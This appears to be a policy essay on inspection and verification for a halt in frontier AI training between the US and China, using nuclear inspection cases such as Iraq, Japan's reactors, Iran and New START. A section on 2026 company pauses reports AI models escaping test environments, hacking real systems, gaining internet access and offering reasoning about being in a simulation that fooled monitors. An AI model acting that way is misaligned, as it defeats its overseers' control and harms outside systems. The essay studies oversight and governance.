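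From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on arms control and protecting nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated monitoring equipment at an institute in Beijing. The program stopped the next year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. An accusation of AI espionage could also stop joint work on verification, even if the researchers had nothing to do with the alleged spying.

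### Could unequal access be fair?

The simplest rule would give each country the same number of visits, but it would produce unequal results. Suppose the United States declares 50 large sites and China declares 10, matching the five-to-one ratio in computing power. If each side may visit ten different sites a year, American inspectors can visit every Chinese site, but an American site that broke the rules would have only a 20% chance of a visit.

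To give every site the same 20% chance of inspection, the agreement could allow ten visits in the United States and two in China, so American companies would host five times as many. Two arms-control treaties have produced similar imbalances by applying the same rules to members with different amounts to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries with more declared chemical plants generally receive more OPCW visits. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

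Washington might still ask for additional visits in China to make up for the missing permits, court records and independent newspapers. It would have a reasonable case, since an inspector there would start with less information. But Beijing would take the request as a sign that China was trusted less. Xi has called for a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Chinese schools teach the history of the unequal treaties that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century. Chinese critics could easily call any agreement that gave Americans extra rights another unequal treaty.

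Beijing could reduce the need for extra visits by publishing a regularly updated list of large clusters and their electricity use. This would give outsiders some of the information they already get from American filings. False entries would be easier to find if foreign journalists and researchers could visit the areas around the sites.

An agreement could also protect what each side most wants to hide. Inspectors could put their own numbered seals on Chinese chips and record only a site's total capacity, not the manufacturers' serial numbers. They would still have to run a speed test, and a dishonest host might slow the chips down during it. Inspectors could check American code through equipment that reveals only an agreed result, once such equipment works. Until then, the two countries could limit inspections to chips, power and network connections. China would then give up more at first,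 so it might ask for something in return, such as looser controls on chip exports.

American officials would probably resist that trade. More chips would help China close the gap that worries them most, and would give inspectors more computing power to monitor. AsiaOne reported that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their technological lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused China of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale", and members of Congress would ask why the United States should reward a country accused of that.

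According to the Center for American Progress, the administration's secret testing framework exempts Chinese models with published weights, so American AI developers can already complain that Washington treats them more strictly than their Chinese competitors. An agreement that sent five times as many inspectors to American sites as to Chinese ones would strengthen that complaint, even if every chip in both countries had the same chance of inspection. In China, the strongest objections would probably come from the security services and from chipmakers whose real output the register would reveal. They would be less likely to object in public, so American negotiators would find it harder to tell whether a Chinese promise had support at home.

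## Does a halt make inspection easier to accept?

A halt would give governments a new reason to admit inspectors. Today, a government that refuses inspectors loses nothing directly, because its companies can keep training. If a halt ended only for countries that admitted inspectors, a government that refused them would keep its own companies from frontier training. But this pressure works only on a government that wants to resume and can't easily restart alone. A halt also leaves the transparency-security trade-off in place, because it doesn't reduce what inspectors could learn.

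### What refusal would cost

Without a halt, a government that considers mutual inspections has to compare two things. It would gain some assurance about its rival, and it would give up some secrets. It should accept if

value of assurance > cost of lost secrets

A halt adds another term, because accepting inspectors also brings training back:

value of assurance + (value of resuming − value of the best alternative) > cost of lost secrets

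"Resuming" means that both countries train again under inspection. The best alternative is a longer halt or a restart without inspectors, whichever the government prefers. If the government would rather prolong the halt than resume, the part in brackets is negative, and the halt makes inspections harder to accept.

Here is how three governments might see the choice. The values are made up, and the value of resuming includes the assurance.

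| Government | Resuming with inspectors | Longer halt | Restarting alone | Most it would give up in secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to resume | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Is behind and prefers the halt | 40 | 60 | 30 | Nothing |
| Expects the halt to collapse | 60 | 40 | 55 | 5 |

If both governments want to resume, they mainly have to settle how much access to allow. The one that loses more from each day of delay has more reason to concede. That could be the United States, which has more computing power available for training, or China, if Beijing thought its companies were about to catch up.

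### When one side likes the halt

A country that is behind has reasons to want a long halt. During a halt, its rival can't use a larger stock of chips to train better models, and the country that is behind gains time to build its own chip factories. China may also have another reason. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably worry less about losing control of a Chinese model than about an American company rushing out a dangerous one under pressure from investors, and a halt would reduce that danger. But this is an American think tank's view of Chinese leaders' thinking, and no Chinese official has said that China would want a halt to last.

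Waiting could also hurt the country that is behind. IFP recommends tighter American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. If Washington tightened those controls during a halt, China might fall further behind in computing power and want to resume sooner. It would also have less reason to join the halt in the first place.

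If nobody may resume training until every country has admitted inspectors, one refusal stops training at every frontier cluster. If each country may resume as soon as it passes inspection, a country that refuses delays only itself while its rival pulls ahead. The second rule is therefore better at getting countries to admit inspectors. But the country that resumed would have to be sure that the other wasn't training in secret, so the checks used to enforce the halt would have to continue in the country that refused.

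### When one side expects a collapse

A government that expects the halt to collapse has little reason to expose its secrets to inspectors, because it could soon be training without them. It might keep its data and staff ready for a quick restart. A rival that noticed would start preparing too, and both would become more confident that the halt was about to fail.

A fixed end date would stop a reluctant country from prolonging the halt indefinitely, but it would weaken the pressure to admit inspectors. Suppose the halt expires after 12 months, whether or not anyone has been inspected. A country that refused inspection in the eleventh month would lose only a few weeks of training, whereas it could lose nearly a year by refusing in the first. Governments would therefore be most tempted to stall near the end, when inspectors might finally have the equipment they need.

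### What a delay would cost a company

An illustrative example shows how much risk a company might accept to end a halt. Suppose it owns a $40 billion campus and writes off the cost evenly over five years. The write-off is about $22 million a day, or about $4 billion over 180 days. Suppose also that a leak through inspectors would cost the company $20 billion. If admitting them would end the halt 180 days sooner, it pays as long as

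added chance of a leak < $4 billion ÷ $20 billion = 20%

Only the added chance counts, because spies might steal the same secret without any inspection.

This calculation exaggerates the pressure on the company. If the halt covers only training, the company can still use the chips to answer customers' requests, so the campus isn't idle. The company has also already paid for the campus, so its loss is the extra value that training would have produced, not the write-off.

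No published figure gives that value directly, but rent is a better guide than a write-off because it shows what a company will pay to use chips now. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the two Colossus sites in Memphis. The table compares both measures, first with the chips idle and then with inference preserving, at a guess, three quarters of their value.

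| What the company loses in 180 days | Loss | Highest added chance of a $20 billion leak worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The whole write-off on a $40 billion campus | $3.9 billion | 20% |
| A quarter of the write-off | $1.0 billion | 5% |
| The whole rent for the Colossus sites | $7.4 billion | 37% |
| A quarter of the rent | $1.8 billion | 9% |

If every company moved its training chips to inference at once, the price of inference would probably fall, and the chips would keep less of their value. A longer halt also increases the loss from waiting. At the quarter write-off, a company facing a two-year wait could accept a 20% added chance of a leak, although it would have time to find other uses for its chips.

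The $20 billion cost of a leak is the weakest number in the example. It is about 2% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in spring 2026, and the company might recover quickly from losing one training method. If a leak cost $100 billion instead, every percentage in the table would be a fifth as large.

Resuming training would also add running costs if it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded safety monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. A company would weigh these costs against the value of resuming training.

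IFP suggests making a slowdown less painful by moving chips and staff away from the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and into inference, new applications and safety work. This would make joining much easier, but it would also give governments less reason to admit inspectors, since they would lose less by staying halted.

### Why governments would count differently

A company can put a price on a lost secret, but a government also has to consider what a rival's armed forces might do with it. Suppose inspectors visit 50 American sites and each visit carries an independent 5% chance of a serious leak. The chance of at least one leak is

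1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Each company might accept its own 5% risk of a leak, but the government would have to expect a leak somewhere. If all the leading companies used similar methods, one leak could hurt them all.

A government loses less than a company does from a halt that also binds its rival. Neither country's military gets a stronger model during the halt, and both can keep using the models they have. The government might still want newer models to defend its computer networks or speed up economic growth. But an adviser concerned only with national security might see no reason to hurry to resume training, unless the government expects to gain more from it than its rival would.

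Companies and their government could disagree about whether to admit inspectors. The US government might stop a company from admitting them even if the company was desperate to resume training, or it might press for inspections when the company was content to keep selling inference.

### Iraq's promised reward

The UN's bargain with Iraq is the clearest case of offering a country an end to a costly restriction in return for verified disarmament. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Resolution 687, passed in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles under inspection. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done this. Ending the ban on selling goods to Iraq depended more broadly on its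 government's conduct.

The promise of relief brought only partial cooperation. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, partly because it hoped to export oil freely again. But it did not admit until July 1995 that it had had an offensive biological weapons program, and it denied having made any of the weapons until August, after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected.

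American leaders gave Iraq good reason to doubt that disarming would end the sanctions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly disagreed with countries that wanted sanctions to end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The oil ban could end only if the Security Council agreed that Iraq had complied, so the United States could use its veto to keep the ban in force whatever inspectors found. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's chairman certify that Iraq had disarmed. He refused, and Iraq stopped the inspections.

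By then, sanctions were also putting less pressure on Saddam's government. To meet an urgent humanitarian need, the UN's oil-for-food program let Iraq sell oil from December 1996 to pay for food, medicine and other approved goods. Smuggling brought in more money that the UN did not control. Inference could similarly reduce the pressure of a halt on AI training, because developers would still earn income from it during the halt.

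The doubtful promise of sanctions relief can't explain all of Iraq's behavior. Saddam also feared that inspectors would help his enemies find him, and his officials hid weapons programs from the start of inspections, before they had waited long for relief. Iraq had also lost a war and was the only country under inspection, whereas the United States and China would both have to open their sites.

Still, an AI agreement could easily repeat a weakness of this case. If Washington and Beijing each had to agree that the other had passed inspection, either could prolong the halt by withholding agreement. Iran's later exchange of nuclear access for sanctions relief also depended on other governments keeping their commitments. An AI agreement could instead list the facts inspectors must establish, such as that the chip register matches the racks and that the meters work. Training would then resume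 automatically after a set number of days unless inspectors reported a specific failure.

### Japan's reactors

Japan's nuclear shutdown is an example of a halt in which companies badly wanted to restart but first had to pass a review. Japan had 54 nuclear power reactors before the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. Those still running afterward gradually shut down for maintenance, and the last one stopped in May 2012. Two restarted that summer under temporary arrangements and stopped again in September 2013. Japan had meanwhile created a new regulator, whose stricter safety standards took effect on 8 July 2013.

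Four power companies applied the same day to restart ten reactors. They had strong reasons to hurry, because Japan was burning imported gas, oil and coal in place of nuclear fuel. The government put the extra fuel bill at about 3.6 trillion yen in the year to March 2014, or roughly $36 billion at the time. The companies had to hand over detailed safety plans and let inspectors check their equipment, but few seem to have preferred to leave a usable reactor idle.

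Even for a willing company, the review was slow. The first reactor to pass, at Sendai in southern Japan, restarted in August 2015, 25 months after its owner applied. By early 2026 only 15 reactors had restarted. Owners had decided to scrap many of the others, and some were still waiting for the regulator, the courts or local politicians. A similar queue would be much more serious in AI. If inspectors cleared American clusters six months before Chinese ones, American companies would have a head start. The two countries would therefore probably insist on restarting on the same day.

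The review also gave companies a reason to mislead the regulator. The owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor rewrote geological data in the documents it had submitted, without telling the regulator. In November 2024 the regulator refused to let the reactor restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath, its first refusal under the new standards. Companies that badly want to resume are more willing to admit inspectors, but also more tempted to deceive them.

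Passing the technical review was not always enough for a reactor to restart. Two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, passed in 2017. The regulator then barred the plant from operating from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures, and local leaders also had to be persuaded. One of the two reactors restarted in January 2026. Like a country that prefers a halt, many people nearby had little to gain from a quick restart, because they faced the risk of an accident while the plant's electricity went to the Tokyo region.

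Japan's reactor shutdown is good evidence that a halt can get companies to accept inspection, but the inspectors worked for Japan's own government. They had no rival power industry to pass reactor secrets to, and the companies could not legally restart without inspection. A halt in AI training would have to impose that same requirement between two governments that cannot give each other orders.

### Two Anthropic models leave the market

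In June 2026, the US government showed that it could impose this condition on an American AI company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Both were back on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Anthropic could not sell them for 19 days, while its competitors kept selling their best models.

A company that has to stop alone is under more pressure than one that stops along with its rivals, because its customers can switch to them. This makes the June case a poor guide to a general halt. The restrictions would also be different. In June, Washington restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, while a general halt would stop every company from training new models but let them all sell the ones they had.

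Because the review framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic had to reveal to get its models back. Nobody has publicly reported an inspection of its data centers. The case shows that Washington can make an American company wait for permission, but a company that answers American officials' questions may still refuse to admit Chinese officials to its data centers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic restart themselves

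The pauses that followed security incidents in July came closer to a halt in training. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that month and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had also broken into real systems during security tests. Both companies paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

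For two weeks, OpenAI stopped this training on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped some other research, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so most of the business kept running. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

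Two outsiders did get deep access to OpenAI around this time. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks of tests, from 21 July to 11 August. David Rein works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Adam Kaufman works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the settings of the system that monitors its AI agents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They then gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

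But Rein and Kaufman studied the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, so they did not evaluate the new safeguards on which OpenAI based its restart. OpenAI is not known to have needed their approval. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI limited them to activity from 7 to 13 July, and they could not run the model responsible for most of that activity.

Anthropic resumed most of its paused training while it was still only planning an independent review by METR. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August, most of it was running again with a new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape, but some high-risk training tasks stayed off until a person could review them. Anthropic later signed an agreement that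 gave METR eight weeks, with the option of more, and wide access to records and employees.

The planned review helped before METR had reported anything. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. Anthropic also concluded that it had been too quick to accept its models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. In tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying incident because they also accepted the model's reasoning. The program that blocks actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably.

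Companies can also dismiss their own warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes mistaken correct warnings about flawed training tasks for false alarms, which kept those tasks in use longer. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but would have had less reason to want the training to continue.

OpenAI soon had to stop again. In September an internal research model exploited an error in the system's settings and briefly gained limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company halted training and testing of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October after adding safeguards and cutting frontier training off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company used its strongest models to attack the new defenses, and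 they found ways out of isolated machines and new routes to the internet. A second stop so soon after the first is a reason to check safeguards before a restart, though outsiders might also have missed the faulty setting.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to admit inspectors before it resumed training, and each had commercial reasons to resume quickly. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both as wanting to look careful without slowing down so much that customers left for a competitor. Both were reportedly preparing to go public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by companies.

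The summer's pauses are therefore good evidence that AI companies can stop some training for weeks and let trusted outsiders read sensitive material, but weak evidence that a halt makes companies accept inspectors, because both companies kept the right to decide on their own when to restart. METR's next review would be a better test if a company promised in advance to keep its largest run on hold until the reviewers had checked the new safeguards. The company would then have to decide how much more to show the reviewers while each day of delay cost it money.

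## What happens when a state withdraws access?

A government might admit inspectors so that its companies can resume training, then shut them out later. Iran has cut IAEA inspectors' access in stages since 2021, usually in response to other governments' actions. The agency's reports record what inspectors could no longer check after each step.

### From the 2015 deal to the removal of the cameras

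In 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Under the deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and gave the IAEA much more access than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant every day, cameras covered the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and instruments measured enrichment continuously. Iran also began applying the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places. In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

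The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In December 2020, days after assassins killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law to end the extra inspections unless sanctions relief returned. Iran stopped allowing those inspections on 23 February 2021.

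Iran and the IAEA agreed on a stopgap under which the cameras and instruments would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. According to the IAEA (2022), the aim was to let inspectors recover the missing record if Iran returned to the deal. Iran said it would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions, and would otherwise erase them.

This gave Iran some leverage. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned rebuke after Tehran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. But the IAEA could not protect its equipment without access to it. That month it found that four cameras from a centrifuge workshop at Karaj were damaged or destroyed, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. Iran had accused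 Israel of sabotaging the workshop in June.

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. Iran called the resolution "hasty and unbalanced" and said it relied on fake Israeli information, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Iran then had 27 cameras taken down at sites including Natanz, Isfahan and Tehran (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). About 40 others stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement, which is separate from the 2015 nuclear deal, required them.

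According to the Arms Control Association, IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned that within three to four weeks the agency would no longer be able to reconstruct what had happened.

### Why new cameras don't repair a gap

Grossi was worried about continuity of knowledge. Inspectors can't measure everything again at each visit, so they measure an item once, seal it or keep a camera on it, and check the seal or the footage when they return. Their knowledge of a site therefore depends on old measurements and an unbroken record of every change since. If there is a gap in the record, they have to measure again, but they can't recover evidence of activities that left nothing to measure.

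A made-up example shows the problem. Inspectors know that a country has 1,000 centrifuges and that its workshop can make ten a day. The cameras go dark for 200 days. When they come back on, the country could have anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 centrifuges. The new cameras will count every later machine correctly, but the doubt about the earlier 2,000 remains:

range of doubt = fastest possible production × length of the gap

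Inspectors could narrow the range by studying purchases of raw materials or interviewing workers, but a host that wanted to hide centrifuges could falsify the records and coach the workers.

The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. In May 2023 it put cameras back in some of them, but it had no access to the recordings. Three years later it still could not estimate how many centrifuges Iran had, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) attributes to the 2021 loss of access.

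A stock of uranium is easier to check after a gap in inspections because it still exists. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, notes that the IAEA had an accurate count of Iran's tagged uranium cylinders from shortly before the June 2025 attacks. If Iran presented every cylinder intact, inspectors could weigh and test them, which would remove much of the doubt. But Iran's most highly enriched uranium could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long. Bombing may also have scattered some of it, so inspectors might never know whether missing uranium was buried under rubble or hidden.

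An AI cluster is more like the centrifuge workshop. After a gap in access, the same chips are in the same racks, and the weights they produced may be on a drive somewhere else.

### Attacks and failed agreements, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

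Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran was to report on the condition of those sites, but the agreement set no deadline. UN sanctions returned later that month because Britain, France and Germany had invoked a clause of the 2015 deal. According to JNS, the secretary of Iran's security council said in October that the return of sanctions had cancelled the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. By then Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

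The IAEA (2026) told its board that until early 2026 Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites but gave them no reports on the bombed sites and no access to them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and all inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June.

Under a memorandum that month between the United States and Iran, Washington would end all its sanctions on an agreed schedule, and in return Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, according to Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026). The two sides gave themselves 60 days to complete a final deal. Grossi said inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). Iran says the United States broke the memorandum and resumed its attacks three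 weeks after the signing, and the talks stalled.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can each veto a resolution (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had still not returned to Iran's bombed sites by the IAEA board's meeting of 19 November 2026. In the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr. They had not seen the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% since June 2025, although IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. Grossi has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

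The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day of the first attacks. Iran told the agency this November that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening more attacks, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

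### The charge that inspectors passed on secrets

In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents. They said the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel later killed. No independent investigator is known to have authenticated the documents. Israel could also have found the names in the large archive of Iranian nuclear papers that its agents stole in 2018.

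Iran raised confidentiality again in November 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Iran asked the IAEA to make sure that nobody disclosed or misused what the agency had learned.

Information leaks from the IAEA's member governments, whatever the inspectors did. The agency sent its confidential November report to members on a Friday, and Reuters and the Associated Press had both seen it that day. A host therefore can't rely on a "confidential" label once dozens of governments have a copy, though this doesn't support the charge about scientists. Because the United States spied through inspections in Iraq, a host would probably suspect inspectors even when someone else had leaked the secret.

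### What Iran gained and lost

In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States say that safeguards obligations "are not negotiable" and that Iran cannot suspend them under any circumstances. In their view, Iran's refusals to grant access brought it repeated censures and a referral to the Security Council. The refusals also meant that no independent party could vouch for Iran when others accused it of hiding uranium.

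Iran replies that it did not benefit from cooperating either. It lost the promised sanctions relief in 2018 while the IAEA was still confirming its compliance, and the 2025 attacks hit declared plants that inspectors had visited for years. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the war caused the loss of continuity of knowledge, that safe access is "materially impossible", and that the IAEA was the first to stop inspections. Najafi also denies that Iran has suspended its obligations.

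His argument is much stronger for the bombed sites than for the cameras. Iran cut back monitoring in 2021 and 2022, when nobody was bombing its nuclear plants. It also kept inspectors out of the damaged sites in the months between the two attacks. The four Western governments say no technical reason now prevents a visit, but this doesn't address Iran's fear that the sites will be bombed again.

Using access as leverage seems to have brought Iran only small and temporary gains, such as when Western governments dropped a rebuke in 2021. The recordings gave Iran bargaining power because it could still hand them over and restore the record. Iran lost most of that power within weeks of removing the cameras, and the board censured it again in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 memorandum offered Iran much more, but it also covered the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, so nobody can tell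 how much of the offer was for access to the uranium.

### North Korea and Russia

North Korea went further than Iran by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. That December, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors.

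The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had served the rest in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been under seal, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007. After the Security Council condemned a rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea expelled them again that month and tested a second bomb less than six weeks later.

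Russia blocked inspections under New START without leaving the treaty. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but both sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. It suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

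The United States lost its best check on how many warheads each Russian missile carried. It could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and a large build-up would have taken years. In January 2025 the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, although it could no longer confirm the exact number of warheads.

When a state formally withdraws, other governments at least know that access has ended. Partial obstruction is harder to respond to, because the host can point to the inspections it still allows, as Iran did when it removed 27 cameras and left 40. Delay can be the hardest, because the host agrees that inspectors should come and disputes only the date. Iran has never said that inspectors may not see the Isfahan plant, but they have been waiting for access since June 2025.

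### How long a gap would matter in AI

All three cases unfolded over months or years, but a large AI cluster works much faster. The table shows the most computation that 100,000 H100-equivalents could do unseen, running at 40% of peak speed as in earlier examples.

| Length of the gap | What it corresponds to | Most hidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | An overnight equipment failure | 10²⁴ FLOP |
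| 28 days | Grossi's longer estimate in 2022 | 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | Notice for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 524 days | Iran's bombed sites, up to 19 November 2026 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If the training limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a country that gave three months' notice of withdrawal and shut inspectors out the same day could train three models at the limit, or one well above it, before the withdrawal took effect. Monthly checks, the IAEA's schedule for highly enriched uranium, would leave just enough time between checks to train one model at the limit.

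A violator could also use a new AI model sooner than a nuclear weapon. North Korea tested its first nuclear device almost four years after it first expelled inspectors. A developer would still have to test and refine a new model, but it could start using the model the day training ended and copy it to other sites.

### Permission that lapses by itself

In the nuclear system, a government that refuses inspectors keeps its plants while others decide what to do. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026, to give Iran time to change course. In those 15 months, a site with 100,000 chips could complete 15 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

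An AI agreement could halt training by default when a state withdraws access. Each permit to train would last only a day and renew automatically while the monitors were sending readings. If the readings stopped, the permit would lapse without a vote that a friendly government could block. All training at the site would then be banned until monitoring resumed, so other countries would not have to prove how large a secret run was. A country that announced its withdrawal would lose its permits that day but have to keep the monitors running through the notice period.

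Requiring inspections before frontier AI training can resume would be useful mainly against obstruction and delay. A government would gain nothing by arguing about dates, and the rule would work best on one that wanted its companies to keep training. It would not stop a government that had decided to break out, as North Korea had.

Revoking a permit also wouldn't stop the chips from running. Once the monitors were off, inspectors couldn't tell whether the cluster was training a model or answering users' requests, so the host state would have to power down the whole site. Satellites might be able to confirm the shutdown by observing the cooling equipment. Unless the operator kept spare capacity elsewhere, the state's hospitals and businesses would lose their AI services during a dispute they had no part in.

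Chips could instead require a new digital code every day, which the inspectorate would issue only while its monitors were working. This would be quicker and harder to evade, but riskier for the host, because a rival that gained control of the codes, or a hacker who blocked them, could shut down the country's largest clusters in a crisis. Armed forces would be especially unlikely to accept that risk.

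### Records outside the country

Under the 2021 stopgap, Iran kept the recordings and could withhold them, so inspectors could not watch months of footage. An AI agreement could require that copies of the power readings, and digital fingerprints of the logs and network traffic, be sent to a neutral country every few minutes. If the host then expelled the inspectors, it could not take back the evidence already sent. Inspectors would also know within minutes if a monitor failed.

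Outside records stop when access ends, so they can settle disputes about earlier activity but not about what the host does afterward. Sending only fingerprints also leaves the underlying data with the host, which could refuse to produce it. Inspectors could then confirm that the host was withholding something, but they couldn't find out what it was. The agreement could treat a refusal to produce matching data as grounds for ending the permit.

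The host would have to accept a growing archive abroad that a rival might steal, or search years later with better software. More detailed logs would be more useful to inspectors but also more dangerous to the host. A compromise would be to encrypt the logs and divide the key between the host and a third party. But if the host could withhold its part, it could stop inspectors from reading the logs, just as Iran kept the IAEA from viewing its sealed recordings. The third party would therefore need a way to open the logs without the host if inspectors lost access, and the host would have to trust it not to open them before then.

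### A fixed time for repairs

Cameras, meters and data cables also break by accident, so ending a permit immediately after every fault would repeatedly interrupt honest operators' training. But with no deadline for repairs, a violator could fake faults to hide a forbidden run. Inspectors could therefore tolerate an outage no longer than the time the site would need to complete such a run. For a site with 100,000 chips, that is seven hours if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and 29 days if it is 10²⁶ FLOP.

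The agreement would have to set the repair period well below that and add all outages together. A developer can save a half-trained model and continue later, so it could spread one forbidden training run over ten three-day outages. It could also use outages at several sites at once, so the total has to include every site in the country.

One possible rule for the higher limit would allow each country enough outage time to complete a tenth of a forbidden run, or 10²⁵ FLOP. A country with a single site of 100,000 chips would get just under three days of outages. A country with ten such sites would get about seven hours per site, so the countries with the most chips would need the most reliable equipment. The agreement would also have to specify when the count resets, or a developer could save up outages from one year to the next.

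To meet such a deadline, the host would have to store spare monitors on site and admit repair teams at any hour. The inspectors would need standing visas, because paperwork can easily hold up a visit, as Russia's complaint about travel restrictions shows. The host would also have to accept that the deadline applied no matter who had caused the fault. Iran and the Western governments still disagree about who is to blame for the missing inspections, so a deadline that took effect only after blame was settled could be delayed for years.

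But if the clock runs no matter who is to blame, a rival would have a reason to sabotage the monitoring equipment. At Karaj, an attack on a workshop damaged the surveillance cameras there. Under an AI agreement, a rival could stop a competitor's training for days with very little effort by cutting a cable or hacking a meter. The agreement could let the victim make up the lost time if investigators found sabotage, but both governments would have to agree in advance on who would investigate.
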